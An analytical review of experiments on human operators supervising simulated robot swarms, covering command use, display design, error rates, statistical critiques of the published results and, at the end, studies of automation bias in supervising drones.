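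The number of interventions varied greatly between operators, from none to seven with M2 and the abstract display. At Oregon State, operators using M2 intervened 1.5 times on average, and the median was 0.5, so half of the 28 operators never overrode the collective.

Robots under M3 do not persuade one another, so the five interventions per operator did not override a group judgement. A target has 20 supporters because robots happened to find it or because the operator sent them there, and some of the interventions must have been operators changing their own minds.

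The intervention figures also suggest that the counts of *abandon* may be too low. Every intervention is an *abandon* command. At 0.09 commands per decision, a Vanderbilt operator would have issued about 1.1 in twelve decisions with M2, but the same operators averaged 2.2 interventions. With M3, the operator would have issued 2.0, but the average was 5.0 interventions. Roundtree and colleagues mention that they could not match interventions to particular decisions, so the counts per decision probably leave out many *abandon* commands. If so, the true figures for the abstract display would be at least 0.18 per decision with M2 and 0.42 with M3. *Abandon* would still be much rarer than *investigate*, but more common than the table of commands shows.

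### How long operators wait before they decide

Roundtree and colleagues measured how long operators took to issue the *decide* command after a collective reached the commitment stage, at 30% support. With model M2, they averaged 41 seconds using the individual display and 39 using the abstract one. With M3, the averages were 36 and 34 seconds. Only the difference between models was significant.

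The researchers treat a short delay as a sign that the operator could predict what the collective would do next, but operators can also delay on purpose. Under M2, support may keep growing without help, so an operator has a good reason to wait. Under M3, waiting achieves little because support spreads only through the operator's commands and the robots' chance discoveries, yet operators still took about 35 seconds. Most of the delay is therefore probably the time it takes to notice that a target has passed the threshold, finish something for another collective, and enter the command. Deliberate waiting may account for only the extra five seconds or so with M2, and even that difference could come from practice.

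The M2 average also covers only decisions in which the operator issued *decide*. If support rose quickly from 30% to 50%, the collective left before the operator could act and the case was excluded, so slower collectives are over-represented. The delay itself is the useful number for a designer, because a supervisor of four groups who has about half a minute to confirm or stop a choice will often miss the chance.

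### Repeated abandon commands

An operator needs to abandon a target only once, but some did it again. Roundtree and colleagues calculated the percentage of times that *abandon* commands exceeded the number of abandoned targets:

| | Individual display | Abstract display |
|---|---|---|
| M2, all decisions | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| M3, all decisions | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| M3, hard decisions | 13.3% | 10.9% |

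They attribute this to the display, which kept showing support for a target after the operator had abandoned it. When a hub moved, a few robots sometimes got lost and stayed behind. Robots receive commands only in the hub, so the command to abandon the target never reached the lost ones, and the software still counted them as supporters. An operator who saw that the count was above zero might repeat the command to lower it. Users of the individual display could also see robots still flying to the target.

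This could explain some repeats, but not all of them. A collective has no lost robots until it has moved, so the explanation does not cover its first decision in a part. Operators also weren't usually reading the figures. With M3 and the individual display, where repeats in hard decisions were most common, the target's information window was open for only 8% of the *abandon* commands.

Two features of the interface may have added to the confusion. A correct *abandon* takes time to work even when no robot is lost, because supporters that are out assessing the target receive the command only when they return to the hub. The circle beside an *abandon* command also stayed green for as long as the command was in force, whereas the circle for *investigate* turned red. An operator who had learned from *investigate* that red meant "done" could easily conclude that the *abandon* command had not gone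 through. Cody and colleagues themselves thought that operators might overlook the circles, and proposed writing "executed" or "in progress" beside each command, or keeping two separate lists.

### Abandoning the best target

A repeated command wastes a few seconds. Abandoning the best target can cost the collective the right answer, and operators did it surprisingly often. With M2, the target they abandoned was the best one available in 32% of cases with the individual display and 44% with the abstract display. With M3 the figures were 19% and 21%. (These must be shares of *abandon* commands, since operators abandoned a target in far fewer than 44% of decisions.)

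The percentages are less exact than they appear, because Roundtree and colleagues averaged the operators' individual percentages. An operator who used *abandon* once can only score 0% or 100%, and both values occur in the data. The difference between the displays was not significant.

The researchers offer several explanations. Supervising four collectives while answering questions may have overloaded operators, so that they lost track and acted on outdated information. The screen updated ten times a second, which may have been too fast to follow. The abstract display shows a target's value as a shade of green in only the top half of its symbol, so two good targets may look alike. Operators using the individual display also often mixed up the collectives, which had Roman numerals, and the targets, which had ordinary numbers.

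Some of the commands probably weren't mistakes, though all of these explanations treat them that way. Each collective started with four targets of its own, so a person who chose one to abandon at random would pick the best about a quarter of the time. Operators with M2 abandoned the best target at least that often, although they steered their collectives to the best target in most decisions. They could probably also recognise a good target when they abandoned it.

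Operators may have abandoned the best targets because they were instructed to keep two collectives from moving to the same target. When two collectives both leaned towards an excellent target, the operator was supposed to turn one away. *Abandon* is the obvious command for that, and the log would record it as abandoning a best target. This would also help to explain why it happened more with M2, where collectives build up support by themselves and can choose the same target, than with M3, where the operator decides which collective supports what. The published analysis does not check, for each command, whether a second collective was after the same target, so it cannot separate such cases from real errors.

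### Remedies for each error

From these results Roundtree and colleagues drew up guidance for designers. The table sets their proposals beside the errors that each could prevent.

| Error | Their explanation | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a good target | Overload, distraction, or values that look alike | Let the operator undo the command; make values easier to tell apart; predict what the collective will do next; stress the goal in training |
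| Repeating *abandon* | The display still shows support | Show zero support at once; stop displaying lost robots after a time; accept the command only once |
| Choosing before the collective knows enough | Too few robots have assessed the target | Accept *decide* only above a threshold, such as 30% support |
| Extra clicks on targets when repeating *investigate* | The operator forgets that the target needs selecting again | Keep the target selected and show what is selected |
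| Confusing a collective with a target | Both have numbers as names | Use letters for one and numbers for the other |

They also recommend commands that add support, such as *investigate*, over commands that block an option. In addition, they recommend collectives that can finish the task without a person and correct for distance by themselves. M2 is meant to do both.

The evidence for these proposals is uneven. The undo button and the 30% threshold were already in the system the operators used, and no experiment compared the system with and without them. Operators abandoned good targets even though they could cancel the command. An undo button helps only a supervisor who notices the mistake, and an overloaded one may not. It might work better to warn operators before a command to abandon the best target in range takes effect, though the warning would be a nuisance when they are keeping two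 collectives apart.

Limiting *abandon* to one use suits a simulation in which the command reliably reaches the hub. Over a poor radio link, the order may get lost, so a supervisor has good reason to repeat it, and software that refused the repeat would make things worse. Roundtree and colleagues acknowledge that their guidance needs testing where bandwidth is limited. If the interface clearly showed that the collective had received the order, supervisors would have no reason to repeat it but could still do so.

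*Decide* has the most immediate consequences of any command but the weakest safeguards. The operator cannot cancel it, and the 30% support threshold guards only against choosing too early. A poor target near the hub can pass the threshold as easily as a good one, and the software will then accept the order to move there.

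## Does the supervisor's intervention improve the result?

With the abstract display, operators clearly improved the collectives' choices. With the individual display, they sped up decisions slightly but barely improved their accuracy. Operators helped most with M1, the original model, which is poor at choosing distant targets, and less with M2, the bias-reducing model.

### Collectives with and without an operator

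Cody and colleagues ran the collectives without an operator on 28 simulated trials, ten times each, and compared the results with those of the 28 people who used the abstract display.

| | Success alone | Success with operator | Time alone | Time with operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, easy decisions | 70.5% | 95.3% | 2.18 min | 2.10 min |
| M1, hard decisions | 6.8% | 56.3% | 3.20 min | 4.22 min |
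| M2, easy decisions | 76.7% | 94.4% | 4.17 min | 3.37 min |
| M2, hard decisions | 64.0% | 81.4% | 5.77 min | 4.67 min |

Operators raised success most, by 49 percentage points, in hard decisions with M1, where the collective alone almost never chose the best target. These decisions took a minute longer with an operator, which gave support for the distant target time to build. With M2, operators raised success in hard decisions by 17 points and saved about a minute. M2 makes robots wait to give distant targets a fair chance, but an operator who can already see which target is best doesn't need to wait.

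Operators also helped in easy decisions, where the best target was close to the hub. Without an operator, M1 missed that target about 30% of the time and M2 about 23%, and for both models, the longer a decision took, the more likely it was to be wrong. Some collectives probably failed to build support for the near target early on and then shifted to another. Operators prevented most of these failures.

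### What the 57% and 25% gains mean

Cody and colleagues' abstract reports gains of 57% and 25% in hard decisions, both in percentage points. Both compare M2 with M1, so neither measures what an operator contributes. The 57% gain is for collectives alone, where M2 succeeded 64.0% of the time and M1 6.8%, making M2 right more than nine times as often. The 25% gain is for collectives with an operator, where the rates were 81.4% and 56.3%, a relative improvement of 45%.

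In the same figures, M2 without an operator did better in hard decisions (64%) than M1 with one (56%), although it took a minute and a half longer. For these decisions, correcting the robots' bias improved results more than adding a supervisor did, and doing both improved them most. In easy decisions, M1 with an operator did better than M2 alone, reaching 95% in about half the time M2 needed to reach 77%. An organisation could therefore keep the faster model, M1, if it knew its decisions would be easy, but it will seldom know this before the robots have searched the area.

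### Little gain with the individual display

Roundtree and colleagues made the same comparison for the individual display, using M2. The collectives chose the best target in 73.7% of decisions alone and 75.0% with operators. With operators, the rate was about four points higher in both easy decisions (81.4% against 77.2%) and hard ones (66.2% against 62.1%). The overall difference is only 1.3 points, probably because the operators' decisions included a larger share of hard ones. Decisions were also about half a minute faster with operators.

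Roundtree and colleagues report that the improvement in success is highly significant, but their test does not suit the data. It pairs each decision made with an operator with each simulated one and checks which has the higher score. A decision with an operator scores either 0 or 100, while each simulated score is an average over ten runs, typically about 70, so a correct decision with an operator scores higher than most simulated ones. If operators are right three-quarters of the time, their decisions score higher in most pairings even when the two averages are the same. A difference of 1.3 points in 336 decisions could easily be due to chance. Cody's comparison has the same flaw, but the gains there are large enough to be convincing without the test.

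### Letting the collective decide or deciding for it

Comparing Roundtree and colleagues' figures for M2 and M3, the operator-dependent model, shows how much the robots' own deliberation helps when a person is present.

| | M2, individual display | M3, individual display | M2, abstract display | M3, abstract display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all decisions | 75.0% | 75.3% | 88.4% | 92.9% |
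| Success, easy | 81.4% | 85.4% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Success, hard | 66.2% | 60.6% | 81.4% | 88.5% |
| Time per decision | 4.32 min | 5.67 min | 3.97 min | 5.32 min |
| Average value of chosen target | 90.3 | 89.5 | 92.1 | 92.2 |

M3 took 1.35 minutes longer per decision with either display. The extra time did not improve accuracy with the individual display. With the abstract display, accuracy was 4.5 percentage points higher, with 312 correct decisions out of 336 instead of 297. At that rate, getting one more correct decision takes about half an hour of added time, spread over about 22 decisions.

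Even this gain is uncertain. Cody and colleagues, correcting for multiple comparisons, found no significant difference in success between M2 and M3. Roundtree and colleagues analysed the same decisions without such a correction and found a significant difference. The result is close to the usual threshold for significance, and M3 had the advantage of coming last. The average value of the chosen targets barely differed between the two (on a scale from 67 to 100), so many of M2's extra errors must have been near misses.

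If the gain is real, whether it justifies the delay depends on how much harm a wrong choice does compared with the good a correct one does. A collective that starts a new decision as soon as it finishes the last would make about 13.4 correct choices and 1.8 wrong ones per hour with M2, and 10.5 correct and 0.8 wrong with M3. Because M2 produces about three more correct choices per hour and one more wrong one, M3 is better only if a wrong choice does more than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good.

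That might hold for an irreversible decision, such as where to land a rescue team when there is fuel for only one landing. M2 is better for a long search of many sites, where a team can leave a poor site and try the next. M2 is also safer over an unreliable link, because a collective under M3 stops making progress when its operator cannot reach it.

Operators did not report that M3 was more tiring, although it needs far more commands. With the abstract display, their average workload score was 51 out of 100 for M3 and 57 for M2, and they rated M3 significantly lower on mental demand and time pressure. Cody and colleagues suggest that with M1 and M2, operators felt they had to act before the collective decided by itself. Practice may again explain part of the difference.

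### Do more commands lead to better choices?

Roundtree and colleagues conclude that the most successful strategy was to build consensus with *investigate* commands, as opposed to ruling targets out with *abandon*. Their evidence is a set of correlations between the number of commands in a decision and whether the collective chose the best target. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. These were the significant ones:

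| Command | Display and model | Decisions | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigate* | Abstract, M2 | Hard | 0.20 |
| *Investigate* | Individual, M3 | Hard | 0.24 |
| *Investigate* | Individual, M3 | Easy | −0.16 |
| *Abandon* | Individual, M2 | Easy | −0.19 |
| *Abandon* | Individual, M3 | Hard | 0.20 |
| *Decide* | Abstract, M3 | All | 0.11 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. For *investigate* in hard decisions, this is 4% with M2 (0.20²) and 6% with M3 (0.24²). In the easy condition, where more commands went with worse results, it is under 3%. Factors other than the number of commands therefore account for nearly all of the difference between good and bad decisions.

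The squared correlations understate the relationship somewhat, because a yes-or-no outcome can't correlate perfectly with a count. If the counts are spread out evenly in rank, the highest possible correlation is √(3*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. For a success rate of 81%, this maximum is about 0.67, so a correlation of 0.20 is still small.

The table also gives little reason to prefer *investigate* to *abandon*. In hard decisions with M3 and the individual display, both commands correlated with success about equally. The only result against *abandon* comes from easy decisions with M2, where operators issued it about ten times in 194 decisions, so a few unlucky cases could produce that correlation.

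The number of tests is another reason for caution. Three commands, two displays, two models and three groupings of decisions (all, easy and hard) give 36 correlations. A result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, so about two of the 36 would pass even if commands had no effect. Six passed, more than expected, but the groupings overlap and the tests treat decisions by the same person as independent, which makes false positives more common. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.14%. Given the sample sizes, chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the strongest of the six around 0.5% of the time, so none of them meets the corrected threshold.

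### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

Even a strong correlation between commands and success would not show that commands cause success. Operators probably step in when a collective is heading for a poor target. Commands would then be most common in the cases most likely to fail, and the correlation would understate how much they help.

Other influences could instead make commands look more effective than they are. In hard decisions with M2 and the abstract display, longer decisions were slightly more successful (a correlation of 0.18), perhaps because robots need time to find and assess a distant target. Longer decisions also give the operator more time to issue commands, so the correlation of 0.20 for *investigate* could come from the length of the decision. Attentive operators may also issue more commands and notice more mistakes, in which case their attention helps the result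 and the commands are partly a sign of it.

The result can depend on how commands are measured. Roundtree and colleagues counted commands per decision and found no significant relationship between the number of *investigate* commands and success for hard decisions with M3 and the abstract display. Using the same data, Cody and colleagues measured commands per minute and found that a higher rate of *investigate* went with slightly less success (−0.19). Successful decisions took longer, so a similar number of commands meant fewer per minute.

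The exception is M1, where the rate of *investigate* commands in hard decisions had a correlation of 0.62 with success, which corresponds to 38% of the variation. This is much too strong to dismiss as a chance result from running many tests. It also makes sense, because M1 alone almost always fails in these decisions, and when a collective has a strong bias towards the wrong target, adding support for the right one is likely to help. With M2, the rate of commands made almost no difference to success. Cody and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the result depends less on how active the operator is.

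Neither team assigned supervisors a strategy, which an experimenter would have to do to settle whether *investigate* is the better one. For example, one group might have only *investigate* and *decide*, and another only *abandon* and *decide*, on identical trials.

### How the display affects intervention

An operator can correct a collective only after noticing that it needs correcting, and operators noticed much more with the abstract display than with the individual display. With M2, people using the abstract display answered 90% of the probe questions about the situation correctly, compared with 65% for people using the individual display.

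| Probe questions, M2 | Individual display | Abstract display |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the situation | 59% | 92% |
| Understanding it | 72% | 88% |
| Predicting what comes next | 65% | 90% |

The gain from intervention differed greatly between the two displays. Using M2, operators improved on the collective alone by about 14 points with the abstract display and by about one with the individual display. The two sets of trials were about equally hard, since the collectives alone scored 74.6% and 73.7% on them. The difference therefore probably comes from the displays, the operators, who were from different universities, or both. The display is a plausible cause because a symbol that summarises the collective shows an operator which target it prefers, while a view of 800 moving robots does not.

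Probe accuracy may exaggerate the difference in awareness, though. Sixteen of the 24 questions were about information that operators could read in pop-up windows. With M2, users of the abstract display kept the window for the eventual target open for 31% of the decision time, and users of the individual display for 22%. Someone with the right window open can read the answer there without understanding the overall situation any better. The open windows also took up screen space, so objects covered slightly more of the abstract display (about 31% against 30%), but the extra clutter doesn't seem to have hurt.

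The individual display also made greater demands on memory. Among people who used it with M2, scores on a working memory test had a correlation of 0.45 with how well they predicted what the collectives would do next. Roundtree and colleagues gave this test only at Oregon State, so there is no equivalent figure for the abstract display. People may have to remember where the robots were a moment ago to judge where support is growing, and a display could show that directly.

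More accurate predictions did not always lead to better choices. With the abstract display, operators answered 90% of the prediction questions correctly under M2 and 77% under M3, but their success rate was at least as high under M3. Prediction matters more under M2, where the collective may decide before the operator intervenes.

### Displays that make predictions

Later designs are therefore meant to do some of the predicting for the operator. Bhagat Smith and colleagues tested two new displays, Informed and Simple, on the same task. Both had progress bars that forecast what a collective would do. The bars made the collectives' behaviour easier to understand and improved the combined performance of the human and robots.

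Predictions can also make up for a slow connection. Roundtree and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which delayed information made it harder for operators to control a swarm. When the display showed each robot's predicted position 20 seconds ahead, operators with the delay performed as well as those without it.

A different kind of forecast helps operators decide how many robots to use. In *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance* (2024), 60 people ran a simulated swarm of parcel-delivery drones. They could add or remove drones, and each added drone raised the cost. In one condition, the software showed them how long the mission would take with the current number of drones. In the other, they had to judge this themselves. The experimenters measured the time taken, the number of drones and completed tasks, and the total cost. The forecasts improved performance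 without significantly changing the operators' workload or how usable they found the system.

The forecasts came from formal modelling. In *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues describe it as a method that software developers often use in design and testing to make sure that components stay within suitable bounds, even in unexpected circumstances. In the parcel task, the model ran during the mission instead.

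In the parcel task, an operator deciding whether to add a drone can compare the expected finishing time directly with the drone's cost. When a collective is choosing a target (a best-of-*n* decision), an equally useful forecast would give the target it is about to choose, the time left before it commits, and the likely effect of one more command. A finishing time alone would encourage operators to speed up a collective that is about to choose the wrong target.

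### When human influence does harm

More control can also make a swarm perform worse. Roundtree and colleagues review several experiments in which the best amount of human influence depended on the task. Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis (2012) had swarms search for and collect items in simple and complex environments. The swarms did best without an operator in simple environments, but in complex ones they did best when the operator could select a group of robots and direct it.

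Walker and colleagues (2013) had operators spread a swarm of robots through different environments. Operators could let an algorithm disperse the robots automatically or send them to particular points. In environments with many obstacles and narrow passages, the robots needed human help. But when operators intervened too much, they kept the algorithm from working, and performance fell. Some operators mostly left the algorithm alone, while others split the swarm into groups and guided each to a different part of the map.

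The closest parallel to the collective experiments is *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019), by Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall. Their robots also had to choose the best of several sites from a hub, and the operator placed beacons to attract support to particular areas. Teams performed well with little operator influence when information about the sites was reliable, but did best with a lot of operator influence when it was inaccurate or incomplete.

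In Cody's results, too, operators added most where the collective was weakest, but the weakness had a different cause. M1's robots measured the targets as accurately as M2's but gave too much weight to nearby targets, and the operator could see the values on the screen and correct for this. Because those values came from the robots, the operator could not independently detect a wrong measurement. A rescue commander who had a phone call from a survivor would have independent information, and could reasonably overrule robots that all agreed on the wrong building.

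## Do the commands that feel effective go with better performance?

Operators' ratings of the commands do not follow the success rates when the model or the display changes. Roundtree and colleagues did not test whether an operator who finds a command effective also makes better choices.

In a questionnaire after each trial, operators rated how effective *investigate*, *abandon* and *decide* had each been, from 1 (not effective) to 7 (very effective). Each rating covered about 20 minutes of work with four collectives, including both easy and hard decisions. The table gives the average ratings, with the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers differed) in brackets. It also shows how often operators thought they had been able to choose the best target, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and how often the collectives actually moved to it.

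| | M2, individual display | M3, individual display | M2, abstract display | M3, abstract display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigate* | 4.68 (1.56) | 5.46 (1.40) | 4.75 (1.53) | 5.18 (1.68) |
| *Abandon* | 4.82 (1.96) | 5.29 (1.84) | 6.18 (1.42) | 5.29 (1.76) |
| *Decide* | 5.29 (1.70) | 6.79 (0.50) | 5.57 (1.99) | 6.54 (0.92) |
| Own performance | 5.25 (1.69) | 5.57 (1.43) | 5.54 (1.29) | 5.75 (1.43) |
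| Success rate | 75% | 75% | 88% | 93% |

Four differences between command ratings were statistically significant. *Decide* scored higher with M3 than with M2 on both displays. *Abandon* scored higher with M2 than with M3 on the abstract display, and with M2 it scored higher on the abstract display than on the individual one. The researchers compared the models using a test meant for separate groups, although the same people had rated both. That usually makes differences harder to detect, so some of the other differences between models may also be real.

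### Ratings beside results

With the individual display, the rating of *decide* rose by 1.5 points from M2 to M3, the largest change in the table. Success stayed at 75%, and each decision took more than a minute longer.

With M3, people using the individual display rated every command at least as effective as people using the abstract display did, yet their success rate was 18 points lower. The differences in ratings are small enough to be due to chance, but a designer relying on the ratings alone would still have had no reason to choose the abstract display.

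*Abandon* is the oddest case. With M2 and the abstract display, it scored 6.18, well above the other two commands. Yet the log records only about one *abandon* for every eleven decisions (probably an undercount), and the abandoned target was often the best one available. *Investigate* had the lowest rating in three of the four columns, although operators used it most and Roundtree and colleagues recommend it.

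Operators' ratings of their own performance also varied much less than their results. If the scale from "never" to "always" runs evenly from 0% to 100%, the average rating of 5.57 for M3 with the individual display corresponds to 76%, almost exactly their actual performance. The average of 5.75 with the abstract display corresponds to 79%, far below the actual 93%, so operators with the better display greatly underestimated how well they were doing.

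They may still have had some sense of it. With M3, the performance item on the workload questionnaire added 9.1 points to the workload score on the individual display and 5.2 on the abstract one. On the standard form, more points mean the person felt less successful, though Roundtree and colleagues seem to read the item the other way.

### What operators may have meant by "effective"

A command can be effective because the collective does what the operator ordered, or because the order helps it reach the best target. The questionnaire did not separate these two senses, and *decide* can easily be effective in the first but not the second. With M3, a valid *decide* sends the collective to the target the operator named, even if that target is the worst in range. An operator who rated *decide* 7 out of 7 and then got a quarter of the decisions wrong was therefore not necessarily mistaken about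 the command.

Several features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the ratings without changing the results. Each would produce a somewhat different pattern, so the table provides a rough check on them.

**Compulsory use.** Roundtree and colleagues themselves suspect that M3's ratings are biased, because the operator had to act for anything to happen. If they are right, *decide* should gain most from M2 to M3, since no decision can end without it. *Investigate* should gain less, since a few robots find targets on their own, and *abandon*, which remained optional, should gain least. The changes come in that order on both displays:

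| Change in rating from M2 to M3 | Individual display | Abstract display |
|---|---|---|
| *Decide* | +1.50 | +0.97 |
| *Investigate* | +0.78 | +0.43 |
| *Abandon* | +0.47 | −0.89 |

The fall for *abandon* fits as well, because under M3 support doesn't spread and the command has less to stop.

People may rate a command as more effective when they can see its result. *Decide* has the most visible result, because the whole collective moves across the map. *Investigate* affects only a few robots, and under M2 the operator cannot tell whether support grew because of the command or because the robots were recruiting one another anyway. Under M3, nearly all growth in support comes from the operator, so the cause is clear. This would explain why *investigate* scored somewhat higher with M3, although each command achieves less there.

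The same idea partly explains the ratings for *abandon*. On the individual display, robots still flying towards an abandoned target seem to be ignoring the command. The abstract display hides them, and with M2 its users rated *abandon* 1.36 points higher than users of the individual display did. But the individual display showed the robots just as clearly with M3, and users of both displays rated the command 5.29, so visibility cannot be the whole reason.

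Another questionnaire, at the end of the experiment, asked people to rank the models by how responsive the collectives had been. All 28 users of the abstract display put M3 at the same end of the ranking, but it is unclear whether they found it the most or the least responsive, because 1 is the best rank according to the caption of the published table, while higher numbers are better according to the accompanying text.

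Practice may account for some of the gains in the command ratings, because M3 always came last. Roundtree and colleagues think this order lowered people's ratings of their performance with M2. Practice should raise the ratings of all three commands, as happened on the individual display, but *abandon* fell by almost a point on the abstract display, so something else also affected the ratings there. The gains were larger on the individual display, where people had completed only one trial before M3 instead of two. Half of the abstract-display operators used M2 in their first trial and half in their second, so comparing the two halves' existing ratings would be a better way to check how much one extra trial adds.

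All 56 people rated *abandon* after the M2 trial, but some had probably never issued it, since half of those with the individual display never overrode a collective. Their ratings may reflect what they had heard in training, or be guesses. The standard deviation of 1.96 is among the largest in the table, which is consistent with some guessing. Lack of use is a poor explanation for the average of 6.18 on the abstract display, though, because half of the operators there had overridden the collective at least twice, and guesses would more likely have pulled the average towards the middle of the scale.

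Compulsory use therefore explains the rating of *decide* best. *Abandon* was most likely rated highly because of a real capability. With M2, it was the only command that could permanently rule out a target, though it did so just as reliably when that target was the best in range.

### The missing correlation

Roundtree and colleagues did not correlate success with the ratings of the commands, so their paper gives no evidence on whether operators who found a command effective were more successful. They did correlate success with many other things, including the number of commands, clicks on the screen, weekly hours at a computer, spatial ability and working memory. The correlations for computer use and working memory were no stronger than 0.17 in either direction. On the individual display, people with better working memory did slightly worse in easy decisions.

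The researchers could run the test on their existing data, because the same people gave the ratings and supervised the decisions. The test would be weak, because with 28 people per display a correlation must reach about 0.37 to be significant, and three commands, two models and two displays make twelve correlations to check.

The ratings of *decide* with M3 would be nearly useless for separating good operators from bad ones, because they hardly differed. If all 28 users of the individual display answered in whole numbers, 23 gave a 7, four gave a 6 and one gave a 5, which is the only combination that produces an average of 6.79 and a standard deviation of 0.50.

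Group averages cannot show whether the people who rated a command as more effective also performed better. The users of the individual display gave *decide* a slightly higher rating and succeeded less often, but within that group the people who rated it highest may still have done best. In an experiment with a single drone, comparisons between groups and within groups did point in opposite directions.

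### Fewer choices, better decisions, less autonomy

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) measured perceived autonomy and performance in the same people. Perceived autonomy, the feeling of making one's own decisions, is related to finding a command effective but isn't the same. The 274 participants, recruited online, watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone, along with readings such as battery level, wind speed and distance to the next obstacle. Towards the end of each video the drone got into trouble, for example because of fog or a failed propeller. Ten seconds later the video disappeared and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions: fly higher, lower, left or right, land at once, or land at a named place.

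One group of participants could select all six actions. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out some actions and left four, two or only one. In the first nine videos, exactly one action saved the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. The tenth drone crashed whatever the participant did, so Faas and colleagues excluded that video when they calculated accuracy. After the first, fifth, ninth and tenth decisions, participants rated their agreement with two statements about autonomy from 1 to 7: that they were too restricted to make their own decisions (scored in reverse), and that they could decide independently how to prevent crashes.

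People with one selectable action made faster and more accurate decisions than any other group, which was almost bound to happen because the only button they could press was the right one. They also felt less autonomous than all the other groups, and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. The gap in autonomy grew with experience. After the first decision, people with a choice rated their autonomy 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than people without one, and after the ninth, 0.6 to 0.9 points higher. Two options were enough to restore most of the feeling of autonomy, since the groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly on it.

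Taking choice away thus lowered perceived autonomy and raised accuracy. In the groups that could choose between two, four or six actions, however, each additional point of perceived autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more accuracy, after Faas and colleagues controlled for the number of actions and how far the person had got in the experiment. Finding the task meaningful or being motivated was not associated with accuracy, but was associated with slower decisions, by roughly a tenth of a second per point.

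Participants may have felt in control because they did well, so the link between the two doesn't show that feeling in control makes people decide better. They learned after each decision whether the drone had survived, and gave their ratings after that. Someone who had just saved several drones had more reason to agree that they could prevent crashes independently than someone who had just crashed one. Faas and colleagues accept that motivation and performance probably influence each other. The statement about preventing crashes also measures both freedom and competence, so agreement with it would rise with success to some extent even if freedom made no difference.

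An earlier experiment by De Vreede and colleagues (2021), which Faas and colleagues review, found the same trade-off. People who always saw an AI's advice felt less autonomous but performed better than people who could choose whether to reveal it. Faas and colleagues suspect that the second group used good advice less often. In both experiments, the benefit of restriction depends on the AI being right. If the AI had greyed out the correct action, people with one option could not have saved the drone.

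The drone study also helps interpret the ratings of *decide*. In both experiments, people had only one way to finish the task. Participants with one button felt restricted, whereas operators using M3 gave their compulsory command nearly the maximum rating for effectiveness. Unlike those participants, M3's operators still chose the target. A high effectiveness rating is therefore weak evidence that a command's user feels free, and a supervisor who feels restricted may still be using a command that works.

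### A study that would answer the question

To find out whether commands that feel effective help, an experimenter has to compare what happened after each command with what would have happened without it. The experimenter can see both in a simulator, but a log of commands and results shows only what happened.

The study could keep the four collectives, the abstract display and M2. M3 would not work because its collectives cannot decide without the operator, which leaves no outcome for comparison. For each decision, the software would randomly choose which of the three commands the operator may use and grey out the rest. If collectives chose better when *abandon* was available, the command would have caused the improvement, because its availability was random.

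This part needs more people than the earlier experiments had. With 28 operators making twelve decisions each, every command would be available in about 168 decisions and unavailable in about 168. At a success rate near 88%, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, but would often miss a smaller one. Detecting a difference of five points would take about 112 operators. The analysis should also look at whole trials, because an operator who cannot intervene in one collective has more time for the other three.

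The second part would measure individual commands. Whenever an operator issued one, the simulator would save the position and state of every robot. Afterwards it would run the rest of that decision many times with the command and many times without it, with no further orders in either case. The effect of the command is then

effect = *S*₁ − *S*₀,

where *S*₁ is the share of runs with the command that end at the best target and *S*₀ the share without it. If the collective succeeds in 80% of runs after an *abandon* and in 65% without it, the command was worth 15 points, even if the operator happened to see one of the failures. An *abandon* that removed the best target would have a negative effect, however good it felt.

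Cody and colleagues ran similar replays, repeating each of their trials ten times without an operator, though always from the beginning. Ten runs are too few to judge a single command. At a success rate of about 75%, the difference between ten runs with the command and ten without it has a standard error of 19 percentage points, which would hide most real effects. With a thousand runs of each, the standard error would be about two points.

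Operators would rate a command only soon after using it, so nobody would rate a command they had no experience of. Each meaning of "effective" should have its own question. One would ask whether the collective did what the operator ordered, and the other whether the order helped it choose the best target. The software should ask the second question both before and after the collective moves, because the drone study shows that ratings are hard to interpret when people already know the result. At the rate recorded for M2, an operator issues about 29 commands in a trial, or one every 40 seconds. Rating all of them would interfere with the supervision, so the software should ask about a random third.

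The experimenter could then compare each operator's ratings with the measured effects of that operator's commands, so that people who rate everything highly would not distort the result. To test whether a visible response raises the rating by itself, the experimenter could show the confirmation of a command immediately in half of the cases and after a delay in the other half. If ratings of how much a command helped rose and fell with its measured effects, designers could use them as an easy guide to which commands to keep. If the ratings followed the speed of the confirmation instead, operators might like a command only because it was confirmed quickly.

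## How do supervisors respond when a unit proposes an action?

People who supervise machines often approve wrong proposals and pass over many right ones. Which error is more common seems to depend partly on how much effort refusing takes. The robot collectives never asked their operators for approval, so the evidence comes from experiments with drones, simulated aircraft and AI agents that write software.

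An approval rate alone cannot show whether a supervisor is doing well, because some proposals should be approved and others refused. Following a machine that is wrong is *overreliance*, and psychologists call the tendency to do so *automation bias*. Refusing one that is right is *underreliance*, and they call that tendency *algorithm aversion*. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two errors that automation bias produces: acting on bad guidance (an error of commission) and missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Approval requests can prevent only errors of commission, since a drone that has overlooked a soldier sends no request about him.

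### Advice, consent and veto with four drones

Rebensky and colleagues compared consent mode and veto mode. They tested 49 people and analysed data from 41, after excluding two for weak English and six for extreme scores on the trust measures. The average age was 24, and more than half had no experience with drones. After about ten minutes of slides and a three-minute practice mission, each person supervised four simulated drones in four five-minute missions, one at each level of autonomy, in varying order. In each mission, they had to label soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose the one route without enemies for a supply convoy.

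| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the drone does | Reports a soldier | Also suggests a label | Also preselects the label | Also confirms the label |
| What the participant must do | Choose a label and confirm | Choose a label and confirm | Confirm or change the label | Nothing |
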